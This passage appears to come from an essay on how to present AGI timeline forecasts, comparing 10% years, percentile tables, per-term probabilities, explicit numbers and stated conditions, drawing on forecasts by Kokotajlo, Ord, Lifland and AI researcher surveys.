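The 10% year is a reasonable way to set a deadline, but it is a poor summary of a forecast because very different beliefs can produce the same 10% year.

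| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI matching top experts (January 2026) | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
| AI researchers, HLMI (October 2023) | 2027 | 2047 | after 2100 |
| Ord, transformative AI (early 2026) | 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |

Under the proposal, Kokotajlo and the average AI researcher would both have announced "2027", although their medians were 17 years apart. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, the 10% year passes without the event nine times out of ten, so readers who take the named year as a prediction would usually be disappointed. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, most people will probably conclude that the post's "this year" was wrong, even though a 10% chance allows for the event not happening.

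The early end of a distribution is also hard to determine. In the combined forecast that the post relied on, 2027 was the lower end of an 80% range. According to a footnote, other forecasts would put the 10% year in 2027, which would make the situation only slightly less urgent. A reader who sees only the year can't tell that it is disputed.

### Three dates, or probabilities for each period

Giving the 10%, 50% and 90% years avoids most of this. The table shows at a glance how Kokotajlo's forecast differs from the AI researchers', and no single year in it looks like the prediction. The AI safety campaigner can still point to the 10% year and the sceptic to the 90% year.

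If a forecaster can't name a year by which AGI is 90% likely, because she thinks it may never arrive, she would have to give her probability of "never" instead. People who are not used to percentiles may also find it odd that someone who expects AGI in 2030 can say "90% by 2050".

Ord suggests another format, which divides a forecast into periods the audience already cares about. He converted Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 into US presidential terms: a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% after that. An official can see from this that no term is safe to ignore. Ord imagines a policymaker summing it up as "no idea when it will happen", possibly next year and possibly six presidential terms away. He thinks this undersells the forecast but is a much better summary than "four years".

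### Numbers, events and conditions

The easiest remedy is to print a number beside each vague word, because the rest of the sentence can stay the same. Lifland and colleagues gave a range for AI that beats top experts but wrote only that a superhuman AI researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027. One reader may take that as 55% and another as 90%. "Likely (about 70%)" would make the meaning clear, if 70% is what they meant. In Budescu's experiments with climate reports, adding numbers reduced misreadings but didn't eliminate them, and the same is probably true of AI forecasts.

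"AGI 2027 (60%)" would be no easier to grade than "AGI 2027", because the percentage doesn't clarify which event is being forecast. The 2034 reports also show that a forecast has to name the event alongside the date, because journalists will copy one without the other. Toner avoids "AGI" in her own writing because experts use it in such different ways. She prefers "human-level AI" and considers it an advantage that the phrase sounds vaguer, since readers who notice that a term is vague are more likely to ask what it means.

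People drop a forecast's conditions more readily than any other part, as the title of the AI Futures Project's own forecast shows. Dropping the condition "if nobody slows development" changes the forecast most for readers who have the power to slow it. One solution is to give probabilities both with and without a slowdown, so that readers don't accidentally quote a conditional date as an unconditional one.

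### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Some scientists object that a percentage makes a hunch look like a measurement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton telling CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". He was talking about the chance of an AI catastrophe, which he himself has put at 10% to 20%. The article lists estimates up to 99.99% and notes that people use "doom" for anything from human extinction to losing control of society. The objection to percentages applies equally to dates, and a commenter on *AI Risk timelines* raised it about *AI 2027*, whose model relied on many intuitive guesses by its authors.

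The objection is right that there is little evidence. The AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts records Kokotajlo's January median as "2030.95", which is useful for plotting a graph but more precise than anyone's knowledge of AGI can justify. Forecasters can avoid this by rounding dates in the next few years to the year and later dates to the decade.

Replacing a number with words would not make the guess any better. A forecaster who writes "soon" is still guessing, and her readers also have to guess what she means. If she writes "about one in three, and I could easily be wrong by half", she acknowledges the uncertainty and still gives them a rough probability.

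A forecast can also be corrected as events unfold if it gives exact figures rather than saying that AI will improve "rapidly". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's figures with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario puts the step from automated coding to superintelligence roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the estimate to about 75%, which brings the dates forward to between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

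Grading of this kind tests the trends behind a forecast more than its odds, which a single event can't confirm or refute.

### Would careful wording lose the urgency?

A dramatic date gets attention. Lifland told AXRP that the response to *AI 2027* was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He believes the title helped many people realise that AGI could come quickly, and that the scenario has brought newcomers into AI safety with a clearer idea of the danger. Far fewer people would have read it if it had been called "AI, 10th to 90th percentile". A wide range also gives officials an excuse to choose the end that suits them.

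Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject during 2027 if the year passes uneventfully, because so many outlets reported an illustrative scenario as a sharp prediction. He advises people not to say things now that would discredit them if transformative AI takes longer to arrive. Under the November forecasts, an uneventful 2027 is less likely but could still easily happen.

Early dates may not create much urgency. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, earlier dates generally didn't make Americans more worried about their jobs or more supportive of government action. Very alarming forecasts can also put people off. One commenter on *AI Risk timelines* said that they would "go fairly crazy" if they truly believed both its 10% figure and its view of the danger. The post's author took this as a sign of wishful thinking, which the commenter denied, and neither persuaded the other about the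 odds.

Campaigners can keep the urgency by stating the reason for it separately from the forecast. "There is a one in four chance of AGI within three years, and the treaty we need will take five to negotiate, so governments should start now" is at least as urgent as "AGI is imminent". Three years without AGI would not prove it wrong, and a reader who disagrees can say whether they dispute the probability, the negotiating time or the need for a treaty.
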